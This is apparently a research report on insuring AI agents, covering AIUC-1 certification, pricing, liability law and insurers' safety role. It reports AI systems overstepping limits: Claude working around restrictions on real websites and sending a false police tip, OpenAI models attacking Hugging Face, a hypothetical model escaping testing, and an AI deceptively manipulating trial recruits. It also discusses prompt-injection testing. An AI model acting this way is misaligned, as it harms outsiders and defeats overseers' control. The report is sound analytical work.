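AIUC employees, including the lead author, helped to write this comparison. They disclose the conflict of interest, and their co-authors reviewed the section for fairness without taking a position on AIUC-1's merits. Some outside evidence supports the comparison. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser also writes that ISO 42001 assesses the management system rather than the agent's behaviour, and that the NIST framework offers no direct route to certification. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines, auditors should look for records of red teaming or penetration testing by independent specialists, but they can mark this as done without requiring a particular score.

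AIUC hasn't given enough support for the "yes" for AIUC-1. The requirements and controls in the July release include qualified testers, a test at least every quarter, and records of the results and repairs, but no numerical pass mark. According to the show notes for *AIUC-1: The First Compliance Framework for AI Agents*, a podcast episode with AIUC's Dattani and a guest from Schellman, "you either pass thousands of adversarial scans or you don't". But a pass could mean blocking 99% of attacks or 80%, and someone who sees only the certificate can't tell which.

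The full results are more useful than a single overall result, which would hide the differences between kinds of failure. ElevenLabs, the voice AI company that AIUC insures, writes that certification produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. A customer or underwriter who sees these rates can judge whether the failures matter. For example, a 2% failure rate on leaking medical records is probably worse than a 10% rate on straying into politics.

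Other insurers need different measurements because they promise different things. Munich Re has to measure how well a system works before it can set the trigger for its performance guarantee. Armilla's cover for AI that underperforms seems to need a similar baseline, since showing that a system has got worse requires a record of how it worked before. A test like this can measure one number very precisely and leave everything else the system might do untested. Trout and colleagues expect performance guarantees to become a smaller share of the market.

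### Scope, auditors and old results

A vendor has a lot of control over its own AIUC-1 assessment. Zeltser notes that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. It could certify a simple support agent, then show the certificate to a customer who is buying a more powerful one. Zeltser advises buyers to check which tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

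The vendor also picks its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Schellman reports that the software company UiPath chose it partly because of their long-standing relationship. An auditor that already knows a client's systems may do a better job, but it also has more to lose by failing that client. AI Frontiers raised this objection to letting developers choose their own certifiers. It applies less to the technical tests, because AIUC runs those itself. The auditor's judgement matters most where a company can meet a requirement with documents alone. Zeltser warns that this is possible in parts of the Safety and Society domains, and the July text supports him most clearly on Society, which has no third-party tests.

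Even a strict test can go out of date within days. Suppose AIUC tests an agent on 1 March and the vendor switches to a new model on 10 March. If the next test is on 1 June, the certificate will cover, for 83 days, an agent that no outsider has tested. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to formally approve a change of model and run its own tests before deployment, but outside testers don't have to return until the quarter is up. AIUC's recommendation to the Financial Stability Board was stricter, with any new model, prompt, tool or permission triggering a fresh assessment of whatever the change affects. Zeltser suggests that buyers ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

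### How much does AIUC lose when a certified agent fails?

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps applicants fix their agents, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more when more companies pass, and it partly evaluates its own work when it tests an agent it helped fix.

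AIUC also has a link to a model developer. Fortune (2025) reported that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's $15 million seed round. AIUC-1 accepts model developers' own test results as evidence on catastrophic misuse. Mann's investment strengthens the case for having someone else check that part of the standard, though it is not evidence that AIUC favours Anthropic.

AIUC replies that insurance corrects the incentive. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani argued that insurers avoid needlessly heavy requirements because customers would stop buying, and lax ones "because they're the ones paying". This is a good argument about an insurer that pays claims from its own capital, but AIUC is a managing general agent, so the insurer behind it pays the claims. According to Mindgard's second-hand account, AIUC earns a commission on premiums and may earn another when claims are low,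 which fits what Dattani has said about its income.

The size of AIUC's stake depends on its contracts. Suppose 100 certified companies each pay a $50,000 premium, for a total of $5 million. AIUC keeps 20% of the premiums, or $1 million, plus 20% of any profit the insurer makes. If claims are $2.5 million and there are no other costs, the insurer makes a profit of $1.5 million, and AIUC's share is $300,000. If lenient testing then raises claims by $2 million, the profit disappears and AIUC loses its $300,000, but the insurer bears the other $1.7 million. On these invented but plausible terms, AIUC bears 15% of the extra losses.

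Strict testing can also lose AIUC money. If it keeps $50,000 a year in certification fees from each company, it loses $60,000 in fees and commission when a customer leaves because the tests are too hard. Five such departures would cost it as much as its whole share of the profit. Some certified companies may not buy AIUC's insurance, since Mindgard describes the certificate and the policy as separate products. If one of their agents fails, AIUC's reputation may suffer, but it won't face a claim.

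The incentive is probably stronger over several years than this example suggests. An insurer that keeps losing money on AIUC's customers can withdraw its capital, leaving AIUC with no policies to sell until it finds another backer. But that threat only works once claims arrive, and a rare, severe failure might not occur for years.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". The warning also applies to AIUC-1, since one company runs the tests for every certified agent. Publishing the pass marks would help customers judge the certificate. The insurers behind AIUC could also pay a different tester to repeat a sample of the tests. They have the most to gain from this because they pay the claims.

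## Can test results set the price of a policy?

Insurers usually price a policy from past claims. A motor insurer knows how often drivers of a given age crashed last year and what the repairs cost, and it can expect much the same next year. AI agents have no comparable record, so Trout and colleagues propose using test results instead. Test results work well for pricing frequent failures, but much less well for pricing rare, expensive ones, which businesses most need to insure against.

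### Why past claims are a poor guide

Few insurance claims carry an AI label. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses put AI second in the insurer Allianz's annual ranking of risks, yet AI doesn't make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz Commercial says this is because insurers file AI losses under cyber, product liability, or directors' and officers' liability, and most insurers aren't set up to track AI's role. Employees also use public AI tools without approval, which makes that role hard to trace. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the same figures could also mean that AI has not yet caused many large losses.

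Lawsuits leave a better public record, but it is still patchy. Many cases settle out of court, and others take months or years to resolve. Judges' opinions can also be vague about the technology. *Visible to the Court* (2026), an analysis of AI disputes in US federal court opinions, found that nearly 40% of the technology was described only as containing AI. Counts of lawsuits also vary by source. In a George Washington University database, AIUC found 173 suits over generative or frontier AI filed from 2023 to 2025. The Information, as cited by Trout and colleagues, reported about 800 AI suits by US consumers in 2025 alone.

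Most of the suits and incidents that become public don't involve agents at work. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a 2026 study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which found that businesses deploying AI barely appear in the data so far. An insurer could use such a record to price cover for an image generator, but would learn very little from it about a retailer's refund agent.

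Public incident databases also rarely give the cost of an incident in dollars, and they can miss failures that nobody notices. For example, an agent may approve the wrong refunds for weeks without crashing or showing another obvious sign of failure. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), which analyses publicly reported incidents, warns that its data probably don't represent how often harms occur.

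Insurers can fill some of the gaps with decades of data from older claims over copyright, defamation and bad professional advice. If a chatbot copies a protected article, the damages should be similar to those for an employee who does the same. Older claims therefore help insurers estimate the cost of a failure but not its frequency, because an agent may make a mistake far more or less often than an employee would.

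A complete record would still go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, it increases eightfold during a one-year policy, and customers will give their agents new work as it grows. Claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the agent that caused the claims may no longer exist.

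Nuclear insurers in the 1970s had very little data, but they estimated about one serious incident every 400 reactor-years, and a later study found that this was the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time had estimated one every 20,000 reactor-years. But a reactor design stays in use for decades, so insurers have time to use an estimate.

CSIS wants the US government to build an AI incident database at the standards institute NIST, modelled on the one aviation workers use to report safety problems. It considers this the cheapest of its four proposals and the one the others depend on. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool their claims data, and argue that insurers lose little by sharing because AI data loses its value within months. If so, a shared database would be of limited use for setting prices. It would probably be more useful for showing which kinds of failure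 are common and what they cost than for predicting next year's failure rate.

### Incidents are growing more slowly than use

AIUC has tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per use, much as road deaths per mile are used to measure whether driving is becoming safer. It built one index of incidents and another of usage, both starting in 2023. The incident index combines reports in the public AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as the number of accounts banned. The usage index combines user numbers, messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending, which counts twice.

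From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. AIUC repeated the calculation 45 times, leaving out one or two sources each time, and this rate fell in 44 of those calculations.

AIUC raises serious doubts about these indices. It has only three yearly figures, and some sources have no data for 2023. The incident index mixes real harm with alleged harm and with attempts that safeguards stopped, so a banned account counts as an incident even if the ban prevented any harm. Most of the usage figures come from consumers, while the insurance is for businesses, which have reasons not to disclose their failures. AIUC also suspects that the press covers a shrinking share of incidents as AI becomes routine, which would lower the ratio even if the technology were no safer.

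Repeating the calculation with fewer sources can't remove a bias that most of them share. The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both incidents and usage gives a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's enforcement figures grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. AIUC suggests that OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations. This is possible, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as an incident.

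Even if the 80% fall is real, an insurer can't cut its prices by 80%, because usage grew so fast that incidents still doubled each year. If a customer followed those averages, a premium based on last year's incidents would cover only half of this year's. Trout and colleagues therefore want premiums to depend on a customer's AI use as well as its revenue or headcount. The cost of the worst incidents also seems to be rising. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline C$812, whereas the solar company Wolf River Electric has sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature lost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

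### From a failure rate to a premium

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for the agent's design, the industry it works in, and the chance that one fault will hit many customers at once. The final division adds the insurer's margin. In the paper this is only a profit margin, but an insurer also has to pay staff and brokers, so the margin in this invented example covers expenses as well.

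| Term | Meaning | Invented value | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Average cost of a failure | $50,000 | $50,000 per failure |
| Probability | Chance of a failure in one interaction | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.05 per interaction |
| Exposure | Interactions in a year | 10 million | $500,000 |
| System factor | Better safeguards than average | 0.8 | $400,000 |
| Sector factor | A riskier industry than average | 1.2 | $480,000 |
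| Accumulation loading | Extra charge for shared faults | 1.25 | $600,000 |
| Margin | Share of the premium for expenses and profit | 25% | $800,000 |

Insurers can estimate the probability of a failure from performance evaluations and use red teaming to help estimate its severity. They should measure exposure from usage records. Trout and colleagues compare this to using devices that record how a company's vans are driven, and suggest that insurers get the usage figures from foundation model providers. A business that uses its agent lightly would then stop subsidising one that runs its agent all day.

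If testers measured the failure rate with the agent's safeguards switched on, the rate already reflects them, so using the system factor to take a further 20% off for good safeguards would count them twice. The discount makes sense only for features the test couldn't capture, such as a plan for shutting the agent down when something goes wrong.

Under this formula, halving the failure rate would cut the business's premium from $800,000 to $400,000. That saving is the most that the premium alone would justify spending on tests and fixes for that year. A $300,000 programme that halved the rate would cost less than it saved, while a $500,000 programme would need another justification, such as winning customers or avoiding losses that the policy doesn't cover. A lasting fix would save money again in later years, although a new model could undo it.

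Halving the failure rate again saves only $200,000 in premium, and halving it once more saves $100,000. The customer therefore saves less with each halving, even though the remaining failures may be the hardest to find. The real savings would also be somewhat smaller than these, because an insurer's staff costs don't halve when a customer's failure rate does.

### How many trials does a rare failure take?

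To get the lower premium, the business has to convince its insurer that the failure rate has fallen. If an agent fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance that it completes n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this drops to 5% when n is about 3/p. An insurer that wants to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p therefore needs about 3/p trials with no failures.

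For a rate of one in a million, this means three million trials. The business in the example handles that many real interactions in about 16 weeks, so a test at the same pace would still be running when AIUC's next quarterly test was due. Showing that the rate had halved, to one in two million, would take six million trials. If each trial cost 10 cents to run and check, the bill would be $600,000, more than the $400,000 saving.

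A smaller test leaves a wide range of possible prices. After 5,000 trials with no failures, the insurer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.06%. That limit is 600 times the rate in the example and, with the other terms unchanged, would raise the premium from $800,000 to $480 million. The test is consistent with both premiums, so an insurer that charged $800,000 would be relying on its own judgement for nearly all of the difference.

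Frequent failures are much easier to price. Suppose a retailer's agent makes a $20 mistake in 1% of refund requests. In 10,000 trials, testers would expect about 100 mistakes, which would put the true rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.2%. At 100,000 requests a year, the expected loss would be between $16,000 and $24,000. That range is narrow enough for an insurer to set a price, but the retailer could cover a loss of that size itself.

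Testers can reduce the number of trials by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent obeys 1% of them. The overall failure rate is one in a million, but a tester who sends only malicious requests needs about 300 trials without a failure to show that the agent obeys fewer than 1%. However, this test can't measure how common malicious requests are in actual use. If attackers start sending 100 times as many, the failure rate rises 100-fold even though the agent hasn't changed.

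Another option is to limit how much a failure can cost. If the payment system rejects any refund above $500, whatever the agent asks for, the insurer knows without running a million trials that a single refund can lose at most $500. The number of refunds also needs a limit, since a thousand bad ones would cost $500,000. Trout and colleagues make a similar distinction between two kinds of defence against prompt injection. Some defences try to recognise malicious text, but an inventive attacker may get past them. Others, such as a design called CaMeL, separate the agent's instructions from the data it reads, which guarantees protection against certain attacks. Trout and colleagues want insurers to charge less when customers use the second kind. This approach seems the most promising way to price rare failures, although it works only for dangers that somebody has thought to block.

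### Pricing from an agent's own logs

Tests happen before an agent does the work, but an insurer could also price the work itself using the agent's trace, the log of its messages and its use of other software. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called trace-economic underwriting, which estimates the loss from one customer's use of an agent for one task. The estimate is this specific because the same action can cause very different losses. Deleting files costs nothing if they are in a test folder but could cost millions if they are a bank's payment records.

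Software sorts each action in the trace into a type, such as reading, writing, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It scores the action on five features: whether anyone can reverse it, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The reversibility score multiplies the other four, so an action that only reads data adds no risk. The overall score combines the average score across actions with the scores of the most dangerous ones. Fixed rules then turn the overall score, the customer's assets and the type of task into a probability and a cost.

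The method applies the policy's terms last. If a task has a 1% chance of causing the $600,000 database loss described earlier, $575,000 of that loss remains after the deductible. If the customer also pays 10% of the remainder, and the method applies a factor of 0.8 for how clearly the agent caused the loss, the expected claim is 1% × 0.8 × 0.9 × $575,000, or $4,140. The premium is the expected claim plus a margin and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

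Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks and 1,000 real traces from coding agents. In the simulation, a single price for all customers of a product differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. Pricing from traces cut the error to $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000.

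These results are stronger evidence that separating customers is valuable than that the prices are accurate. The researchers generated the losses with their own rules, and the trace-based price uses the same information as those rules, so it was bound to do well. They based the size of losses on 31 public cases because insurers' claims weren't available. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are reasonable but can't confirm the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues describe the results as evidence for comparing policies, not as final insurance rates.

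A separate check on 5,000 real coding traces better shows how much a trace reveals. The risk score ranked a dangerous run above a safe one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions reached only 68%. The researchers prefer their own score because a customer or claims adjuster can see how it works, which matters when they dispute a bill.

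Better prices did not reduce losses in the experiments. Losses fell only when the method used the trace to decide when to pause an agent for review, restrict it or stop it. On the 1,000 real traces, this cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by an estimated 72%. It required reviewing 18.8% of tasks, compared with 51.3% for a panel of AI reviewers that gave the same protection. Nobody actually stopped those agents, so the 72% depends on the method's assumption about how much each intervention would reduce the loss.

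The method also requires the agent to have a defined role, meaning fixed kinds of task, limited permissions and a history of similar work. Xu and colleagues prove that the number of past tasks an insurer needs grows with the number of features needed to describe the agent's behaviour. A refund agent with three tools might qualify after a few months, but a general assistant that can use any software and set new goals would not. Xu and colleagues advise against ordinary insurance for such an assistant.

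### How large a discount can a safer agent earn?

Other insurers already reward safety with lower prices. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give customers with excellent security, such as reliable backups and a second login step, discounts of up to 25%. Premiums for nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports. American anaesthetists who adopted recommended safety practices got discounts of 15% to 25%.

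On the $800,000 premium in the example, a 25% discount would save a business $200,000 and a 40% discount would save it $320,000. Both are less than the $400,000 it would save under the formula by halving its failure rate. The gap would be wider for a business that cut its failures by 90%, which would save $720,000 under the formula but only $200,000 with a 25% discount. The insurer would keep the difference until a competitor offered a better price.

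No AI insurer seems to have published a comparable discount. Trout and colleagues write that AI insurance should aim for price differences like those in cyber and nuclear insurance, but that goal doesn't give a business a figure to budget with. A company deciding whether to spend $300,000 on testing would need a written offer from its insurer stating the required test result and the premium reduction.

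## Do AI companies face enough liability to need cover?

An owner can get an insurance discount for a safer agent only on losses the owner would otherwise have to pay. When an agent harms other people, the owner has to pay only what a law or contract requires. At the end of 2026, a small software vendor can owe far more than it owns. The largest developers can pay most claims themselves, but the worst claims would be too large for them or their insurers to pay.

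### Who pays when an agent gives dangerous advice?

Suppose a pharmacy chain buys a customer-service agent from a small vendor, which built it on a foundation model. The agent tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a medicine, and he ends up in hospital. He has a claim worth $500,000 and could sue the pharmacy as deployer, the vendor as developer of the application, or the model provider.

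In most countries he could sue for negligence, which means proving that a company failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused his injury. The pharmacy is the easiest company to sue, because he dealt with it directly and it chose to let an agent answer questions about medicines. The vendor might be liable if it never tested the agent on questions about doses.

The model's developer is harder to hold liable. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a developer that does the standard red teaming and evaluations is unlikely to be liable under US negligence law, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. He compares this to a car accident case, where a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would probably consider how the developer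 tested its model, but not whether it should have released such a poorly understood system.

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

Product liability is usually easier for the victim, who has to show that a product was defective rather than that its maker was careless. US courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to go ahead, but that ruling doesn't bind other courts.

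The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so AI companies can be liable for harm caused by defects. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. An injured customer must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The customer can also sue the maker of a defective component, which could include the model provider, and contracts cannot remove these rights.

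However, the directive protects only people, not companies, and only against death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use solely for work. It would not help the online shop whose order database an agent deleted. It would not have helped Jake Moffatt either, because he lost only money.

The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these other claims easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so victims who lose only money still depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member countries.

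### How contracts move the bill

Companies often agree in advance who will pay, for example through an indemnity, in which one company promises to cover another's legal costs and damages. Suppose the vendor has indemnified the pharmacy, while the model provider's terms limit its liability to the $20,000 the vendor paid it in the past year. The pharmacy pays the customer $500,000 and claims it from the vendor, which recovers at most $20,000 from the model provider and bears at least $480,000 itself. If the vendor can pay the pharmacy only $200,000, the pharmacy loses $300,000.

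A careful pharmacy would therefore require the vendor to carry insurance. The vendor also has to check its policy, because many liability policies exclude amounts a company owes only because it signed a contract.

Indemnities can also move costs towards the model provider. Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed uncapped indemnities, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Without a cap, Anthropic must pay the full amount of any claim they cover. Model providers' indemnities usually cover copyright claims rather than harmful actions by a customer's agent.

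Disclaimers and liability caps bind only the parties that agree to them. When a rogue agent breaks into a company's systems, that company usually hasn't agreed to any, so it can sue for its full loss, though it must still prove its case.

### Trout's test for when insurance makes companies safer

A company may take too little care even when the law makes it liable. Trout proposes judging insurance by first finding what makes an uninsured company take too little care, then asking whether an insurer could correct it.

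The best-known cause is judgment-proofness, which means a company can't pay damages beyond what it owns. Suppose a startup with $1 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of damage. If $50,000 of testing and repairs would halve that chance, the work would prevent $100,000 a year in expected harm. But the startup can't lose more than its $1 million, so the work would save it only $5,000 a year in expected losses. If the startup had to carry $20 million of insurance at a price that matched its risk, the same work would cut its premium by about $100,000 a year, and the startup would do it.

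The startup won't buy that insurance voluntarily, because it would pay about $200,000 a year to remove an expected loss of $10,000. This is why Trout thinks judgment-proof companies need a legal requirement to insure. He cites research on environmental damage that found strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem and concluded that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

Economists have noticed a small effect in the other direction. If the startup goes bankrupt, the $50,000 it spent on testing would have gone to its victims anyway, so the testing cost it nothing. With the risk down to 0.5%, this lowers the expected cost of testing by only $250. Trout accepts that the effect matters little for rare disasters.

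Competition can also make developers less careful about safety. A developer that delays a release for testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and some of its safety research will help the rival too. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that delaying or restricting a model for more testing could affect its competitive position. An insurer that covered both developers could require the same tests from each, so neither would gain by skipping them.

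Founders may also be overconfident. If they put the chance of a $20 million loss at 0.1%, they will plan for an expected loss of $20,000, but an insurer that puts it at 1% will base its premium on an expected loss of $200,000. Finally, a company may expect the government to rescue it after a disaster, which has much the same effect as free insurance with no conditions.

Whether insurers can correct these problems depends on the customer, the risk, the type of insurer and how insurers compete. The founders' premium helps only if the insurer estimates the risk better than they do. Trout also notes that critics have documented insurers underpricing risks to win market share and encouraging customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

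He expects insurance to do more in some kinds of accident than others. The table gives his examples for AI developers.

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | Someone follows a model's faulty advice and suffers a minor harm | A model reproduces another person's copyrighted material |
| Rare and above $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug to a major technology platform and causes widespread shutdowns | A model escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes |

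Trout expects the largest benefit from insuring rare, severe harm to outsiders. If an agent keeps getting refunds wrong, the retailer will notice and switch to another vendor, so the vendor has a reason to fix the agent even without insurance or a lawsuit. Outsiders can't apply that pressure because they aren't customers. Companies also have little experience of rare disasters to correct their overconfidence, and such a disaster may cost more than they own.

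There are exceptions for harm to customers. Customers often can't tell how safe a product is, and a certificate is more credible if the company behind it loses money when the product fails. Trout also thinks insurers can fund shared safety research and protect an industry's common reputation.

AIUC's certificate fits the first exception, but most AI insurance on sale in 2026 covers ordinary failures, where Trout expects less benefit. His argument therefore gives limited support to the market his employer sells in, although a law requiring specialist cover for catastrophes could bring AIUC business. He also relies mainly on economic theory and doesn't estimate how large the benefit would be.

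The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 closely resembled Trout's example of an escaped model. In November, California sued OpenAI over its models' attacks on Hugging Face and other companies, accusing it of developing a dangerous product (Novak Jones, *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Models' Attacks on Hugging Face, Other Companies*, 2026). Harm to outsiders can therefore lead to an expensive lawsuit. But OpenAI is one of the world's richest startups and may not need an insurer to pay.

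### Can the largest developers insure themselves?

Anthropic can pay most ordinary claims. The Associated Press reported that investors valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion in cash before the share sale. The $1.5 billion it agreed to pay over pirated books is just over 1% of that. But Anthropic also needs cash for its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion.

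Sellers reports that insurance did not cover all of Anthropic's book settlement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds to cover multi-billion dollar AI lawsuits* cites the Financial Times for the claim that Anthropic partly funded it from its own resources. EconoFact notes that the exact share is unclear.

The amount of OpenAI's cover is also uncertain. The $300 million figure reported in October 2025 came from people familiar with its policy, but another person put the amount significantly lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). All agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims OpenAI might face. Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, told the Financial Times that insurers broadly lacked the capacity to cover model providers.

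OpenAI therefore considered self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. The Decoder put OpenAI's investor funds at roughly $60 billion. OpenAI also discussed a captive, an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive keeps money ready for claims, but the parent still bears the losses. No outside underwriter questions the parent's testing unless the captive buys reinsurance from a company that does.

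In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October to go public, Anthropic warned that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Sellers also reports rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders personally.

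Companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. But few warn investors that their technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a phrase Nolan (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the danger.

A developer that pays its own claims keeps all the savings from preventing them, so it has good reason to test for ordinary failures. That incentive is weaker for disasters it could never pay for. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million a death, the damages would be $10 trillion, almost six times Anthropic's first-day valuation, and its shares would be worth much less after such an event. Once damages are large enough to bankrupt a developer, further harm costs it nothing more, so Anthropic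 is as judgment-proof as the startup for harm on this scale.

### Failures that produce no claim

Some serious failures cause too little damage for anyone to sue. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Someone marked the tip as spam, and the police later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

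Anthropic described the incident's impact as minimal. Even if the police had spent $500 of staff time on the tip, a lawsuit would have cost far more than it could recover. An insurer that looked only at claims would miss the incident, even though an agent that works around restrictions could do much more damage elsewhere. Even so, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, so liability is not the only reason a developer acts on a near miss.

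Other harms are large in total but small for each victim. If an agent overcharges ten million people by $5 each, the loss is $50 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. A class action can combine such claims, but only if the victims discover the overcharge and can show who caused it. Weil adds that no one could bring an ordinary damages claim over AI-generated misinformation or election interference. A developer may also cause harm indirectly, he notes, by publishing details of its system that help rivals catch up and push other companies to release products carelessly. The people those products harm could not plausibly sue the first developer.

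Governments can bring cases that individuals can't. Eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harms they attribute to ChatGPT (Novak Jones, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children*). Texas sued later that month, accusing the company of deceiving and harming Texans (Klibanoff, 2026, *Texas Attorney General Sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). States often seek civil penalties in such cases, but insurers can't always pay them. California's insurance code, for example, bars insurers from paying penalties in suits that the attorney general brings under the state's unfair competition law.

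A penalty that no insurer can pay may deter a company more than one it can insure against. But an insurer gains nothing by funding tests to prevent a penalty it won't have to pay.

### Should a near miss cost billions?

Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the disasters they risk as well as the harm they cause. He would start with strict liability, under which a developer pays for foreseeable harm from its systems even if it took reasonable care. US law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Weil argues that strict liability would not slow AI development much as long as its benefits clearly outweigh its risks, because customers would accept higher prices to cover the liability.

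Weil would then add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but Weil would also charge the company for the chance that a similar system could have hidden its aims until it was able to cause a catastrophe.

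The size of the award depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a $10 trillion catastrophe follows, on average, 1,000 near misses that reach court. An extra $10 billion in damages for each near miss would make developers pay for the full risk in advance, and Anthropic could afford several such awards. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, each award would have to be $1 trillion, which no developer could pay. Weil acknowledges this limit and says governments may need to approve AI systems before release if near misses are likely to be rare. Courts would also need much better methods for estimating the risk.

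US constitutional law is a more immediate obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful. If the compensatory damages were the $500 of police time, a punitive award of nine times that amount would be $4,500. Courts can consider harm the plaintiff might have suffered, but in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's calculation depends on harm to millions of such people. A legislature might avoid these limits by setting a fine for near misses, but officials would then have to estimate the risk.

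The proposal would also bring in little money from insurers in places that bar them from paying punitive damages, such as California. Weil separately supports requiring developers to carry insurance, with the amount based on the most harm a system is likely to cause.

Very large awards could also discourage developers from looking for near misses or reporting them. Anthropic published its findings about Claude when the known damage was minimal. If each incident might cost $10 billion, its lawyers would have good reason to advise against publishing. Lower penalties for prompt disclosure would help, but a developer that expected a lower penalty would have less reason to prevent the incident.

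## What safety work have insurers paid for in other industries?

Insurers in several industries have helped expose failures and prevent more of them, even though fear of lawsuits can lead a company to hide its failures. Trout and colleagues offer electrical fires, car crashes, anaesthesia and nuclear power as models for AI insurance. They chose these four cases because insurance worked well in them, so the cases can show what insurers can do but not how often they do it. In three of the four, insurers paid for less of the safety work than the success stories suggest.

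### A laboratory for electrical fires

Fire insurers in Chicago gave William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, money for the laboratory that grew into Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. They did so after he inspected the new electrical installations at the city's World's Fair in 1893. The fair ran without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill began with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to Brady's *129 Years*.

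Insurers paid to start UL, but manufacturers came to pay for its testing, so the insurers got decades of product testing for the cost of setting up a laboratory. A lamp maker, for example, paid UL to test its lamps because the UL mark helped sell them. AIUC's customers pay for certificates for much the same reason.

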